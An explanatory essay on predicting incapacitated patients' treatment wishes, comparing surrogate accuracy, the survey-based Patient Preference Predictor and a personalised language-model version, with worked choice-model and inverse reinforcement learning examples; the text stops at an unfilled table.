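# Learning a patient's values: the person's own choices or statistics about other people

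## What is being inferred, and on whose behalf?

Patient preference prediction means trying to work out what treatment a person would want when illness or injury has left them unable to say. Relatives and doctors do this every day without a formal method. Since 2007 a group of bioethicists has proposed that a computer should help them, and there is a lively dispute over whether it should learn from surveys of people who resemble the patient or from the patient's own choices, records and words. The dispute is partly about accuracy and partly about whether accuracy is enough to respect the person.

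*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with the case of S, a married 26-year-old woman who collapses at home in cardiac arrest. She survives, but the lack of oxygen severely injures her brain. Six months later, after a long hospital stay and much rehabilitation, she has hardly recovered. Her diagnosis is a persistent vegetative state, in which a patient may open her eyes but shows no sign of awareness. She depends on artificial nutrition and hydration, and the staff discuss with her family whether to continue this treatment or withdraw it and allow her to die. S left no written instructions, and her husband and her parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted.

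The question in that conversation is what S would want, and S cannot answer it. Nobody has asked the husband or the parents what they would want for themselves.

### Who decides, and by what standard

Decision-making capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a treatment decision. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* sets the legal test for it in England and Wales. A person lacks capacity if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves them unable to do at least one of four things: understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a decision. Everyone is presumed to have capacity, and an unwise decision does not by itself count as evidence against it.

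S is an extreme case, and many other patients are less completely incapacitated. *Advance directives, proxy opinions, and treatment restrictions in patients with severe stroke* covers 60 patients, of whom physicians judged 49 unable to decide about limits on their treatment. The reason was reduced consciousness in 14, aphasia (a loss of language) in 10, cognitive impairment in 6, and some combination of these in the rest. Capacity can also come and go, and a patient can have it for one decision and lack it for another. The commentary to the Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act* (2023), a model law that US states may adopt, gives the example of someone who knows they want their adult child to decide for them but cannot follow the risks and benefits of a particular treatment.

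An advance directive might have spared S's family the argument. In this document, a person states treatment wishes, or names a surrogate, before losing capacity. A surrogate is the person, usually a relative, who decides for an incapacitated patient. Many people never write a directive, and those who do often just name a family member, as *Patients' priorities for treatment decision making during periods of incapacity* (Rid, Wesley and colleagues, 2014) points out. Naming a surrogate settles who will decide but not what the patient wants. Even a detailed directive may not cover the situation that arises, and few 26-year-olds will have written anything about tube feeding after six months in a vegetative state. The model law's form now has space for goals and values as well as particular treatments, because nobody can write an instruction for every circumstance.

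Without a directive, doctors have to find a surrogate. The model law ranks the spouse ahead of the parents, so in a state with that rule S's husband would normally decide. The drafters present the list as an attempt to match what the majority would want, citing research showing that most Americans choose close relatives for this role, with spouses the most common first choice. They concede that it will fit some people badly. So the default rule already rests on a prediction, drawn from statistics about other people, of whom S would trust. That prediction is the basis for her husband's authority, but it isn't evidence that he is right about her wishes.

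In the United States, a surrogate is supposed to follow the standard of substituted judgment, which means choosing what the patient would choose if they had capacity. *Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients* (Rid and Wendler, 2014) describes the usual order. The surrogate follows a clear advance directive if there is one, and otherwise uses substituted judgment. If the patient's wishes remain unclear, the surrogate picks the treatment that best promotes the patient's clinical interests. This last step is a narrow version of the best-interests standard, which means choosing the option that does most for the patient's overall well-being.

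English law makes best interests the governing standard from the start, but the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* requires the decision-maker to consider the person's past and present wishes and feelings, and the beliefs and values that would probably have influenced their decision. The decision-maker must also, where practicable and appropriate, take account of the views of those who care for the person or have an interest in their welfare, and the Act does not rank a husband above parents here. Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025), in *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, argue that both substituted judgment and best interests give strong reason to weigh the patient's preferences. Substituted judgment aims to follow those preferences, while best interests treats them as evidence of what is good for the patient. According to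 *Admission to intensive care*, a 2026 paper on very old patients, directives and relatives' statements bind doctors in some countries but are only advisory in others.

The inference is therefore made on behalf of the patient as she was when she last had capacity. Some writers think the family's well-being should also count, even against what the patient would have wanted. Earp and colleagues don't take a side on that, but they note that the conflict may be rarer than it looks, since most people care how their illness affects their family. If S would have wanted to spare her parents, a good prediction about S already includes that wish.

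All this would matter much less if medical facts alone could determine the right treatment. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, observe that doctors could default to an option that is clearly best. In many cases there is no such option. A treatment may lengthen life but make it worse, and how to trade one against the other depends on what the patient cares about. Clarke, Harrison and colleagues (2013), in *How are Treatment Decisions Made about Artificial Nutrition*, describe the evidence on artificial nutrition decisions as uncertain and the decisions as often ethically complex. For S, the central medical facts are fairly clear, but they do not settle whether to feed her. Feeding will keep her alive, but a scan cannot show whether she would have thought that worth having.

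### Choice, preference and value

"What the patient wants" can mean three things. A choice is what a person picked on some occasion. A preference is what they would pick from a given set of options. A value is something they care about that leads them to pick one option over another.

A man with a morbid fear of needles refuses intravenous antibiotics for a serious infection. His choice is the refusal recorded in his notes. His preferences also include what he would choose in other situations. He would refuse the drip again tomorrow, but he would accept the same drug as a tablet. He values getting well and going home, and he sees his fear as an obstacle to both. Suppose the infection then worsens, he loses consciousness, and only the drip will work. A doctor who follows his last choice will withhold it, and so will a doctor who correctly predicts what he would choose if he woke still afraid,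 but a doctor who follows his values will give him the drug.

The usual definition of substituted judgment does not settle which of these doctors is right. "What the patient would choose" most naturally means the patient's preference, and on that reading the man goes untreated. In their 2026 paper, Earp and colleagues use the fear of needles to answer a critic, Schwan, who had asked what a predictor should aim at. They say it should aim at values, meaning it should find treatment consistent with the patient's deeper commitments, and that a decision caused by irrational fear, weakness of will or a passing emotional state is a poor guide to those commitments.

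That seems right for the needles, but it makes the task harder. If the man had refused because he felt he had lived long enough, the entry in his notes would look the same, but giving him the drug would be a serious wrong. S did not leave even an ambiguous refusal to interpret, and nothing in the case suggests that she ever faced a choice about tube feeding. Any answer has to come from what she cared about more generally, or from what other people in her position say they would want.

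### Two sources of evidence

The idea of relying on other people came first. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, proposed a "population-based treatment indicator", partly because surrogates predict patients' choices correctly only about 68% of the time. Their example is a 70-year-old Native American man with a PhD and severe Alzheimer disease who develops pneumonia. Nobody knows whether he would want antibiotics. A clinician enters his condition and his characteristics into a computer, which estimates from the preferences of similar people how likely he is to want them. If it turned out that 90% of highly educated Native American men over 50 would decline antibiotics in those circumstances, the authors argue, that would be strong evidence that he would decline too. (The 90% is made up for the example.)

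By 2014 the proposal was called the Patient Preference Predictor (PPP, or P3 in some later papers), a name it has kept. The algorithm would predict a patient's treatment preference from the survey answers of people with similar characteristics. In Rid and Wendler's plan, a representative sample of adults would state how they want doctors to treat them in a range of situations that differ in the burden of the treatment and in the likelihood, quality and duration of the outcome. A statistical model would then relate the answers to the respondents' characteristics. Surrogates and clinicians would consult the model together, and only when both the patient's wishes and clinical interests are unclear.

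For S, a PPP would estimate what most people like her want. Earp and colleagues suppose that it might find most young women of her age and background against continued tube feeding. Shalowitz and colleagues cite an actual national survey with a similar result, in which 75% of 1,311 adults would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. But a coma is not a vegetative state, and S may be like the quarter of respondents who did not give that answer.

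The 2024 paper that describes S also proposed the Personalized Patient Preference Predictor, or P4. A P4 would predict a patient's preferences from material by or about that patient, such as her emails or past treatment decisions. It would usually be a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict and produce more of it. Fine-tuning would then train the model further on a smaller, specialised set of data, in this case S's own. The P4's proponents imagine that its prediction could differ from the one for her group, because her writing and other digital traces might indicate a high chance that she, unlike most women of her age, would want feeding to continue. Both predictions are hypothetical. In April 2026 the proponents still had no completed prototype of their own, although another team had built and tested a related system with different machine-learning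 methods.

The two proposals use more similar evidence than their names suggest. Rid and Wendler's planned survey has about 83 items on individual characteristics, and only 13 of them are sociodemographic facts such as age, gender and income. Another 18 concern attitudes and values, including religion, political views and the activities that a person values in life. Earp and colleagues allow for a P4 that starts from a model of population-level data. The proposals differ mainly in how they get from the evidence to the prediction. A PPP takes a fact about S, even one about her values, and bases its prediction on what other people with the same trait want. A P4 is hoped to infer from the same fact what follows for S herself. It is an open question how far a language model can do that, since it learned how values connect to choices largely from other people's writing.

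### Three tests of a prediction

The obvious test is how often the prediction matches what the patient would want, but this is hard to measure. S cannot confirm an answer now, and she never will if feeding stops. Earp and colleagues (2026) note that even a patient who recovers may hold a different view afterwards. Researchers therefore put hypothetical scenarios to people who have capacity, and check whether a surrogate or an algorithm can predict their answers. This measures agreement with a stated preference, so a method that withheld the drip from the man with the fear of needles could get a perfect score. The answers are also unstable. Kim (2014), in *Improving Medical Decisions for Incapacitated Persons*, gives the reliability of people's preferences for future medical decisions as 60% to 80%, and argues that nobody can validate a PPP beyond that limit.

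A second test is whether a prediction is reasons-responsive, meaning that it depends on the considerations the person took to matter and would change if those considerations changed. If S had come to believe, a year before her collapse, that every human life is worth sustaining in any condition, a predictor that uses only her age, gender and education would still give the same result. According to Earp and colleagues, the strictest critics of the PPP hold that decisions for a patient should draw only on the reasons, values and evidence that the patient did take into account or would have, so by their standard the PPP fails however accurate it is.

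On one view, a surrogate respects S simply by getting the right answer, while on another the means matter too. S might have objected to strangers' survey answers having any influence on her treatment, or to software going through her private messages. These objections express second-order preferences, which concern how decisions are made or preferences inferred rather than which treatment is given. A P4 could correctly predict her treatment choice, and base that prediction on her own reasons, but still violate these preferences.

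### Why this is a value-learning problem

In artificial intelligence, value learning is the task of building a system that infers what people value from evidence such as their choices, ratings or words, when nobody can write those values down in full beforehand. Earp and colleagues cite research on aligning language models with human values, both in general and for specific individuals, as one reason to think that a P4 is feasible.

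Predicting for S is a hard case of this task because the system cannot ask her and has limited evidence about her. Most of that evidence will concern other matters, since people write about work and holidays far more often than about feeding tubes. Earp and colleagues list language models that predict how a person will rate a film as one of the successes, but a viewer can watch the film and correct the prediction. If a prediction about S is wrong, she may live on for years in a state she would have hated, or die when she would have wanted to live, and nobody will be able to find out.

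## How well do relatives and group statistics predict what a patient wants?

Researchers measure relatives' accuracy by asking a patient what they would want in a hypothetical scenario and separately asking the surrogate to predict the patient's answer. In one study, patients imagined that a major stroke had left them in a coma and on a breathing machine, and that after a few months the doctor thought recovery was unlikely. They then said whether they would want the doctor to try to revive them if their heart stopped.

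### How often relatives are right

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006) combines 16 studies of how well surrogates predict patients' choices, covering 151 scenarios, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and 19,526 paired answers. Surrogates predicted the patient's choice correctly 68% of the time. More than 90% of the scenarios involved life-saving or life-sustaining treatment, so many of the wrong answers would have led to patients dying or being kept alive against their wishes.

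Surrogates chosen by the patient predicted the patient's wishes no more accurately than the next of kin whom the law would appoint. Surrogates who had already discussed treatment with the patient did no better than those who had not. Shalowitz and colleagues cite several studies in which physicians predicted patients' wishes less accurately than surrogates did.

A later review reports a similar figure but reaches a more hopeful conclusion about discussion. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024) covers research on dementia published from 1991 through 2022. Median accuracy was 71%, and about half of the studies fell between 64% and 75%. The median gives a study of 14 pairs the same weight as a survey of 2,750, so the three-point increase over the 2006 figure means little. The highest score, 100%, came from eight surrogates who had watched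 a video of a patient with advanced dementia and had only three types of care to choose from.

Clayton and colleagues count five studies in which planning or discussion did improve accuracy. In one of them, with 300 pairs, the odds of a correct prediction were 1.89 times as high if the patient and surrogate had discussed end-of-life care in detail. But in the survey of 2,750 pairs, surrogates who had had such discussions were less likely to say they were unsure and no less likely to be wrong. *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, describes the wider literature in much the same way. Detailed conversation may well help, but families who have such conversations probably already know each other better, and comparing families cannot separate the two effects.

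Accuracy depends a good deal on the question. According to *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*, an earlier review found that surrogates did better when the scenarios were extreme, when they had to choose between two answers, and when researchers told them to use substituted judgment. In one study of 60 pairs in Clayton and colleagues' review, surrogates were 51% accurate for the patient's current health and 30% accurate for a scenario involving cancer. The 68% is therefore an average over a particular set of questionnaires, not the chance that S's husband is right about tube feeding.

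### One rule for everybody

The computer that Shalowitz and colleagues imagined in 2007 would take account of a patient's age, education and ancestry. They built and tested a much cruder preliminary indicator, which makes the same prediction for every patient in the same condition, because the published surveys described Americans in general and did not show which kinds of people wanted which treatments.

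They based the rule on two findings. Most Americans regard a permanent coma, or a permanent inability to reason, remember and communicate, as no better than death. And many want life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance of a state they find acceptable. The rule therefore predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of ending up able to reason, remember and communicate, and will refuse it if the chance is lower. For S, the prediction would depend only on her doctors' estimate of that chance, not on anything else about her.

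To test the rule, the authors went back to the scenarios from the surrogate studies and kept those that reported both how often surrogates were right and what percentage of patients wanted the treatment. They dropped any scenario that did not involve a life-saving treatment, did not describe the treatment or the expected outcome, or ended in a state on which they had no survey data. Rid and Wendler report that 47 scenarios remained. If 80% of the patients in a scenario declined the treatment and the rule predicted refusal, the rule scored 80%. Across these scenarios, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates were right 78.4% of the time.

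Both figures are about ten points above the 68% in the full review, probably because of how the scenarios were selected. Shalowitz and colleagues suggest that many of the remaining scenarios were easier because they involved the patient's current health or familiar situations such as coma and cardiopulmonary resuscitation. The exclusions would have made the questions easier because, where surveys have found a clear majority view, a relative who guesses the common answer will usually be right. The comparison therefore shows a tie on relatively easy questions, but it doesn't show that either method reaches 78% on the hard ones, where families need help.

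The 1% threshold had little to do with the result. Many scenarios gave no numbers, so the authors had the rule predict refusal when the description of the patient's prospects was negative and acceptance when it was positive. In the stroke scenario, the doctor thinks recovery "unlikely". If that means a 5% chance of regaining the three abilities, the rule as written predicts that the patient wants resuscitation, but the version the authors tested predicts refusal. In effect, they tested a policy of going with the majority when the outlook is plainly good or plainly bad.

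Treating every state in which a person can reason, remember and communicate as acceptable is also a problem. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which a majority of seriously ill patients rated incontinence, dependence on a breathing tube or a feeding tube, and the need for constant help from others as equal to or worse than death. People can be in any of these states with a clear mind. The 2007 rule would predict that they want to be kept alive, which would be wrong for many of them.

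Still, at least one other study found the same tie. Rid and Wendler describe research on 401 patients and their chosen surrogates, in which the group's average preference predicted individual patients' choices as accurately as the surrogates did. This is a problem for anyone who defends surrogates on grounds of accuracy, since most of the surrogates had presumably known the patient for years.

### How the Patient Preference Predictor would work

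If a rule that uses no information about the individual patient can predict that patient's wishes as well as a spouse can, a model that uses some might do better. Rid and Wendler based their 2014 proposal for a patient preference predictor (PPP) on this reasoning.

It would begin with a survey of 110 to 130 questions. Respondents would first describe themselves and their general goals, such as whether they would rather prolong life at the cost of its quality. They would then consider 10 to 20 treatment scenarios. Each scenario would specify how impaired the patient already is, the burden of the treatment, and its possible outcomes. In one example, an unconscious patient could undergo a very burdensome treatment. It offers a good chance of returning to good health for a normal lifespan, a low chance of 6 to 12 months in poor condition, and a slight chance of death. Without treatment, the patient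 will receive palliative care and die.

These features can combine in millions of ways, so the designers would have to pick the scenarios most common or most difficult in practice. For each one, respondents would rate how much they want the treatment and how strongly they feel about it. They could also name treatments they would refuse in every scenario, such as blood products.

Suppose the statistical model is ready, and a 57-year-old woman with a college education is unconscious after a head injury, with less than a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate. The model would use her circumstances and characteristics to estimate the probability that she would want treatment. If the estimate were 20%, the model would predict that she would refuse, and her family would know that the prediction had a one in five chance of being wrong.

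The clinician and the surrogate could treat the estimate as one more piece of information or as a default recommendation, and the surrogate would keep the right to decide either way. The companion paper, *Use of a Patient Preference Predictor to Help Make Medical Decisions* (2014), argues for adding the estimate mainly because clinicians and families can share a decision, as they already do in good practice, without knowing what the patient wanted. Surrogates who are confident that they know the patient's wishes often find the burden of deciding easier to bear. Rid and Wendler admit that the predictor could also make things worse for a surrogate who felt sure, by showing them a numerical chance of being wrong.

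A subtler problem is that the model would get much of its information about the patient from the surrogate. Age and gender are easy to confirm, but a daughter may not know how much her father feared suffering, and she may assume that he was as religious as she is. The more the model relies on such details, the more it depends on the surrogate's judgment, which it was meant to improve.

In 2014 there were no data on how accurate such a model would be. Rid and Wendler expected it to beat surrogates because predicting the average preference is already as accurate as surrogates are, and because age, gender, race and other characteristics correlate with treatment preferences. They also pointed to research in other fields that compared expert judgment with statistical formulas. The formulas were more accurate in 60% of comparisons and equally accurate in the other 40%. The analogy is loose because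 a husband, unlike an expert assessing a stranger, knows things about the patient that no survey records. Testing has been slow. *Patient preference predictors revisited* notes that 18 years after the original proposal no such predictor was in clinical use, although a Swiss team reported on a machine-learning version in 2025.

### What accuracy hides

Using a characteristic that is correlated with patients' preferences does not necessarily produce more correct predictions.

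If 750 of 1,000 patients in the same condition would refuse a treatment and 250 would want it, a rule that predicts refusal for everyone is right 75% of the time but wrong about all 250 who would want it. Unlike the chance errors of a good test, these errors are certain for anyone who would want the treatment.

Now suppose a demographic fact splits the patients into two groups of 500, and 80% of one group and 70% of the other would refuse. Knowing a patient's group moves the estimated probability of refusal from 75% to 80% or 70%. But refusal is still the more likely answer in both groups, so the model still predicts it for everyone. It is right about 400 patients in the first group and 350 in the second, so its accuracy is still 75%.

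A characteristic raises accuracy only if most patients who have it choose differently from most patients overall. Suppose instead that 200 of 1,000 patients share a religious commitment and only 35% of them would refuse treatment, against 85% of the rest. The overall refusal rate is still 75%. The model now predicts treatment for the 200 religious patients, which is correct for 130 of them, and refusal for the other 800, which is correct for 680. Its accuracy rises to 81%, but it is now wrong about the 70 religious patients who would refuse, whose choice was predicted correctly by the simpler rule of predicting refusal for everyone.

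Rid and Wendler mention in a note that, in the study of 401 patients, adding age, education and other characteristics to the model did not improve its predictions. They put this down to the sample, which was over 65, about 90% white, about 70% Protestant and mostly in good health. A more varied sample might well give a different answer. But if the researchers counted correct predictions, the characteristics could have been informative without changing the count, as in the 80% and 70% example.

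A change in the estimated probability can be useful even when accuracy stays the same. A surrogate torn between two readings of what her husband once said might reasonably give more weight to an 80% estimate than to a 70% one. But the change alone can't identify which patients are in the minority.

Relatives may not be much better at that. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, a study separate from the 2006 review, surrogates agreed with patients 76.5% of the time across four scenarios. The table covers three of these scenarios, each with a clot-dissolving drug as the alternative. The last two columns are calculated from the study's counts for 200 pairs.

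| Choice offered | Surrogates correct | Correct if everyone is given the majority's answer | Patients in the minority whom surrogates identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% | 1 of 5 |
| Drug or a procedure to remove the clot | 87% | 90.5% | 2 of 19 |
| Drug or a standard randomised trial | 74% | 78.5% | 9 of 43 |

Nearly every patient in the first row wanted the drug, so surrogates could score very well there even though they recognised only one of the five patients who did not. A statistic called kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance, given how common each answer is. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. In the first scenario kappa was only 0.18. In the fourth, which offered a trial with an adaptive design, patients were more evenly divided and kappa was −0.02, so the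 surrogates did no better than chance.

The majority column slightly overstates the group method's accuracy, since it takes the majority from the same patients whose answers it predicts. Someone who had to choose the rule beforehand might have guessed the majority wrong. The choices were also about emergency treatment and research, and relatives may know more about a person's attitude to years of tube feeding than to a clinical trial. Even so, the figures suggest that much of what looks like knowledge of the patient in these studies may be knowledge of what most people want.

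An accuracy score also gives every error the same weight. In the example of the 1,000 patients, all 250 of the first rule's errors would leave people without treatment they want. A method whose 250 errors all kept alive people who had wanted to die would get the same score. Surrogates' errors also differ in direction. In a study of 64 pairs that Clayton and colleagues summarise, a low level of advance planning was associated with too little treatment when the surrogates were Black and too much when they were white. A PPP that learned from group data would have its own pattern of errors, which matters whether or not one accepts the moral objections to using such data.

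### Is there a settled preference to predict?

Kim's objections go further, because they concern what any predictor could achieve. Surrogates' accuracy, about 68%, is already within the 60% to 80% range that he gives for the reliability of people's own preferences. On his argument, surrogates may therefore be close to the best score attainable, which would leave a PPP little room to improve on them. He also argues that a sizeable minority of people may have no preference to predict. If S never formed a view about tube feeding, a survey that made her tick a box would have recorded an answer, but she might have answered differently the next day.

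Other evidence is consistent with Kim's range. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a systematic review that found most patients' end-of-life preferences were stable over time, while about 30% changed unpredictably.

But the ceiling on accuracy depends on why people's answers are unstable. Suppose patients answer the same yes-or-no question twice and 68% give the same answer both times. This could happen if each person has a usual answer and gives it 80% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). A predictor that always gave each person's usual answer would then be right 80% of the time, well above surrogates' accuracy. The same 68% could also arise if 36% of people have a firm view and the other 64% answer at random (0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68). In that case, even the best possible predictor would be right only 68% of the time.

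So Kim's two objections depend on each other. If instability comes mostly from people who have no view, surrogates could be near the limit, but if it comes from ordinary wavering, they have room to improve, though they would still fall far short of perfection. We can't tell which is the case from a reliability figure alone.

The PPP's proponents have a partial reply. Rid and Wendler accept that predictions will never be fully accurate, but they would use a PPP only when the patient's wishes are unclear, so it should be compared with a surrogate who is also guessing. Unstable preferences are as much a problem for the surrogate as for the model. Shalowitz and colleagues add that questionnaires may overstate how well surrogates do, since relatives in a hospital have to absorb complicated medical facts while frightened and grieving. That is plausible, but they don't measure how large the effect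 is.

The best answer to Kim's point about people without preferences is the design of the survey. Rid and Wendler want respondents to have enough information to give a considered answer, and to say which option they prefer and how strongly. This would not give people preferences they lack, but it could show which scenarios leave many people undecided. The estimate for such a scenario might be close to 50%, and the family would then know that the patient's predicted wishes gave them little reason to choose either way.

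## How can a system learn one person's values from their choices?

If the survey estimate for someone like S is near 50%, any further guidance has to come from S herself. Economists and computer scientists have long inferred what people care about from their choices, and most of their methods start from the same simple model.

### A model of a single choice

The model represents each option as a set of features. A treatment's features might include extra months of life, pain, and time in hospital. The person gives each feature a weight, positive if they want it and negative if they want to avoid it. Adding up the weighted features gives the option's utility, a number for how much the person wants it.

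If people always picked the option with the higher utility, they would be easy to predict. But they get tired, misread questions and think of things the researcher left out, so the model only makes the better option more likely:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(U_A − U_B)))

U_A and U_B are the utilities of the two options, and k measures how consistent the person's choices are. If the utilities are equal, the person is as likely to choose A as B. If A's utility is one unit higher, they choose A 73% of the time when k is 1 and 98% of the time when k is 4.

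*Quantifying patient preferences for inpatient pharmacist consultation*, a study of hospital patients in Sichuan, China, sets out the theory behind the formula. An option's utility is the sum of a systematic part, based on its features and their weights, and a random part, based on unmeasured influences. The person picks the option with the higher total. The formula follows if the random parts have an extreme value distribution. More randomness means a smaller k.

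The weights and k only appear multiplied together, so doubling every weight has the same effect as doubling k. If all of a patient's estimated weights are small, she may care little about any of the features or she may have answered carelessly, and we can't tell which from her choices. The ratios between her weights don't have this problem and are usually what a doctor needs, because they indicate how much pain she would accept for another month of life.

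### Three choices and what they leave open

Suppose a patient rates the burden of a treatment in points and accepts the treatment when that burden is less than w times the months gained. The only unknown is w, the number of points of burden he will accept for each extra month.

He accepts a treatment that offers 12 months at a burden of 4, so w must be above 4/12, or 0.33. He declines 3 months at a burden of 4, so w must be below 1.33. He then accepts 6 months at a burden of 5, which raises the lower bound from 0.33 to 0.83, so w lies between 0.83 and 1.33.

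An offer of 10 months at a burden of 6 is worth accepting if w is above 0.6. Every value still in the range is higher than that, so the model predicts that he will accept, although he has never faced this offer or accepted so high a burden. An offer of 5 months at a burden of 5 has a threshold of 1.0, which lies inside the range, so his past choices fit either answer. If he still has capacity, this is a good question to ask him, because a yes would narrow the range to between 1.0 and 1.33 and a no to between 0.83 and 1.0.

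So far the calculation assumes that he never makes a mistake. To allow for mistakes, give treatment a utility of w × months − burden, give refusal a utility of zero, and set k at 1. For simplicity, suppose that w can only be 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5, each equally likely at the start. According to the formula, someone with a w of 1.0 would give these three answers 53% of the time, compared with 37% for a w of 1.5 and 10% for a w of 0.5. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, multiplies each starting probability by the matching figure and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Because the starting probabilities are equal and the three figures already add up to almost exactly 100%, the figures are also the new probabilities.

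A w of 0.5 was impossible on the strict reading, but it now has a 10% probability, because he might have accepted the 6 months by mistake. Averaging over the three values of w, the model gives a 92% chance that he accepts 10 months at a burden of 6 and a 62% chance that he accepts 5 months at a burden of 5. If he were much more consistent, with a k of 5, the same answers would give a w of 1.0 a 93% probability. The results also depend on the starting probabilities, which usually come from other patients.

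This approach depends on the model having the right features. Perhaps the man wants to live long enough to attend his daughter's wedding in five months. He would then accept 12 months, decline 3 and accept 6, as he did. He would probably also accept 5 months at a burden of 5, the offer that is hardest for the model to predict. No value of w describes this man, but we couldn't tell that from his three answers.

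### Choice experiments with real patients

Real treatments differ in more than two ways, and a discrete choice experiment estimates a weight for each difference. *Beyond the Average* (Wickramasekera, Rowen and colleagues, 2026) reports one with 350 people in the UK who had ulcerative colitis, a chronic inflammation of the bowel. Between 20% and 30% of patients eventually need surgery to remove some or all of the bowel, and some operations leave a stoma, an opening in the abdomen through which waste passes into a bag.

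The researchers began with 20 features and reduced them to seven with the help of patients and clinicians. These included quality of life, the need for a stoma, the risk of complications, and how often and how urgently the patient would need the toilet. Each patient answered nine questions. Each question described two unnamed operations and the option of staying on medication, and the patient chose one of the three. Software picked combinations of features that would reveal the weights efficiently.

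The simplest analysis assumes that everybody has the same weights, and on that assumption patients seemed to favour medication. A mixed logit model lets the weights vary from person to person. In that model, the average preference for medication was slightly negative, but preferences varied very widely. Some patients strongly preferred medication, some strongly disliked it, and others were indifferent.

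The weights are easy to read as trade-offs, so a surgeon or a patient can check and dispute them. On average, women disliked a temporary stoma about as much as one extra bowel movement a day (weights of −0.28 and −0.29), and they disliked a permanent stoma more than seven times as much (−2.15). Men disliked permanent stomas even more.

The researchers used Bayes' rule, as in the example above, to estimate one patient's weights from the group's. They took the starting probabilities from the spread of weights across the sample and updated them with the patient's nine answers. They then predicted how three randomly selected patients would choose between medication and four real operations. Patient A had a 98% chance of choosing medication. Patient B had a 0.09% chance of choosing medication and was most likely, at 53%, to choose an operation that joins the small bowel to the rectum without a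 stoma. Patient C was almost equally likely to choose either of two operations, at 29% and 28%, so the prediction was no useful guide to which of the two to prefer.

These predictions are less personal than they look. The model estimates 14 weights for each patient from only nine answers, and the rest of the information comes from the other 349 people. Wickramasekera and colleagues acknowledge this, and they have not yet checked the predictions against what patients later choose.

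Other choice experiments depend on the group in the same way. *Patient and physician treatment preferences in relapsed/refractory follicular lymphoma* estimates each patient's weights from their own 12 choices and information from the other respondents. The more patients differ, the more this could mislead, and they can differ a great deal. *What matters most to patients with multiple myeloma?* analysed 475 completed experiments and found that every feature had a weight close to zero for at least one patient and a weight at least 30 times larger for another.

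*Embedding a Choice Experiment in an Online Decision Aid or Tool* (Wickramasekera, Shackley and Rowen, 2025) describes how some decision aids already include choice experiments to help patients clarify their values. The colitis researchers plan a tool that would show patients their own results as they answer, so they could say if a result looked wrong. Patients who have lost capacity would need to have answered beforehand, and nobody could ask them whether the result looked right.

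### From single choices to sequences

Many medical decisions are steps in a longer course of treatment, and a model that treats each step as a single choice can give a badly wrong estimate of the patient's values. Suppose the man in the worked example agrees to one cycle of chemotherapy with a burden of 4, which by itself would give him only one extra month. If we treat this as a single choice, w must be above 4, which contradicts his refusal of three months at the same burden.

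But the first cycle also leads to a scan, which has a 50% chance of showing that the drug works. If it does, a further course would give him 12 more months for another 4 points of burden. If it doesn't, he stops. Starting treatment is therefore worth w − 4 + 0.5 × (12w − 4) = 7w − 6. That is positive if w is above about 0.86, which fits his earlier choices.

Inverse reinforcement learning applies this kind of calculation to whole sequences of actions. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) traces the problem to a 1998 paper by Stuart Russell. The method starts with the possible situations, the actions available in each, and the probability that each action leads to each new situation. It then looks for a reward function, which gives each situation a score, that makes sense of the person's actions as a way of collecting reward over time.

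*Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) uses almost the same formula as the choice model. It replaces an option's utility with the total reward a person can expect from taking an action now and choosing well afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. A consistency parameter has the same role as k.

A sequence of choices contains more evidence than a single choice, but interpreting it requires more assumptions. In the chemotherapy example, an observer has to know what the man expected from the scan. If he thought the drug had only a 10% chance of working, the same decision would imply that w is above 2. A hospital record may show that he agreed to treatment but not what anyone told him about the odds.

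Even if the system knew his expectations perfectly, there would be no unique answer because, as Brown and colleagues note, infinitely many reward functions fit any given pattern of ideal behaviour. In their example, a person shows a robot how to set a table by placing a vase in the middle. The person may want the vase in the centre, or above a cup, or may not mind where on the table it goes.

In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues introduced a way to choose among the candidates using the principle of maximum entropy. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the result as the least committal reward consistent with the behaviour. It reproduces how much of each feature the person's actions led to and assumes nothing further. Brown and colleagues use a Bayesian approach, which keeps many candidates and gives each a probability. The Bayesian approach seems safer for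 a decision about life support, because a family ought to know if two very different accounts of the patient fit her record equally well.

A system that keeps track of its uncertainty can also choose what to ask next. Brown and colleagues' system asks about the situation in which its current best guess could lead to the greatest loss, which may not be the one it is most unsure about. Doubt over whether a patient wants a second blood test matters much less than doubt over whether she wants a ventilator. The system stops asking when its estimate of the near-worst-case loss falls below a set limit. Brown and colleagues tested it on small grid worlds, a driving simulator and a table-setting robot, but not on medical decisions.

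*Can an Algorithm be My Healthcare Proxy?* (McElfresh, Dooley and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical medical version called PrefList. A 73-year-old man whose lung cancer is in remission fills in a questionnaire. The system works out that his cancer may return and asks whether his wishes would change if he had a year to live. He says no, so it asks about one month. His doctors later see only his answers, not the model's predictions.

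### What a P4 would learn from

S answered no such questionnaire, but she probably left thousands of messages. Much of the appeal of a P4 is that it could work from whatever material exists. Earp and colleagues describe five versions in their 2024 proposal, which developers could also combine. The last column applies them to S.

| Version | Material | Could it help with S? |
|---|---|---|
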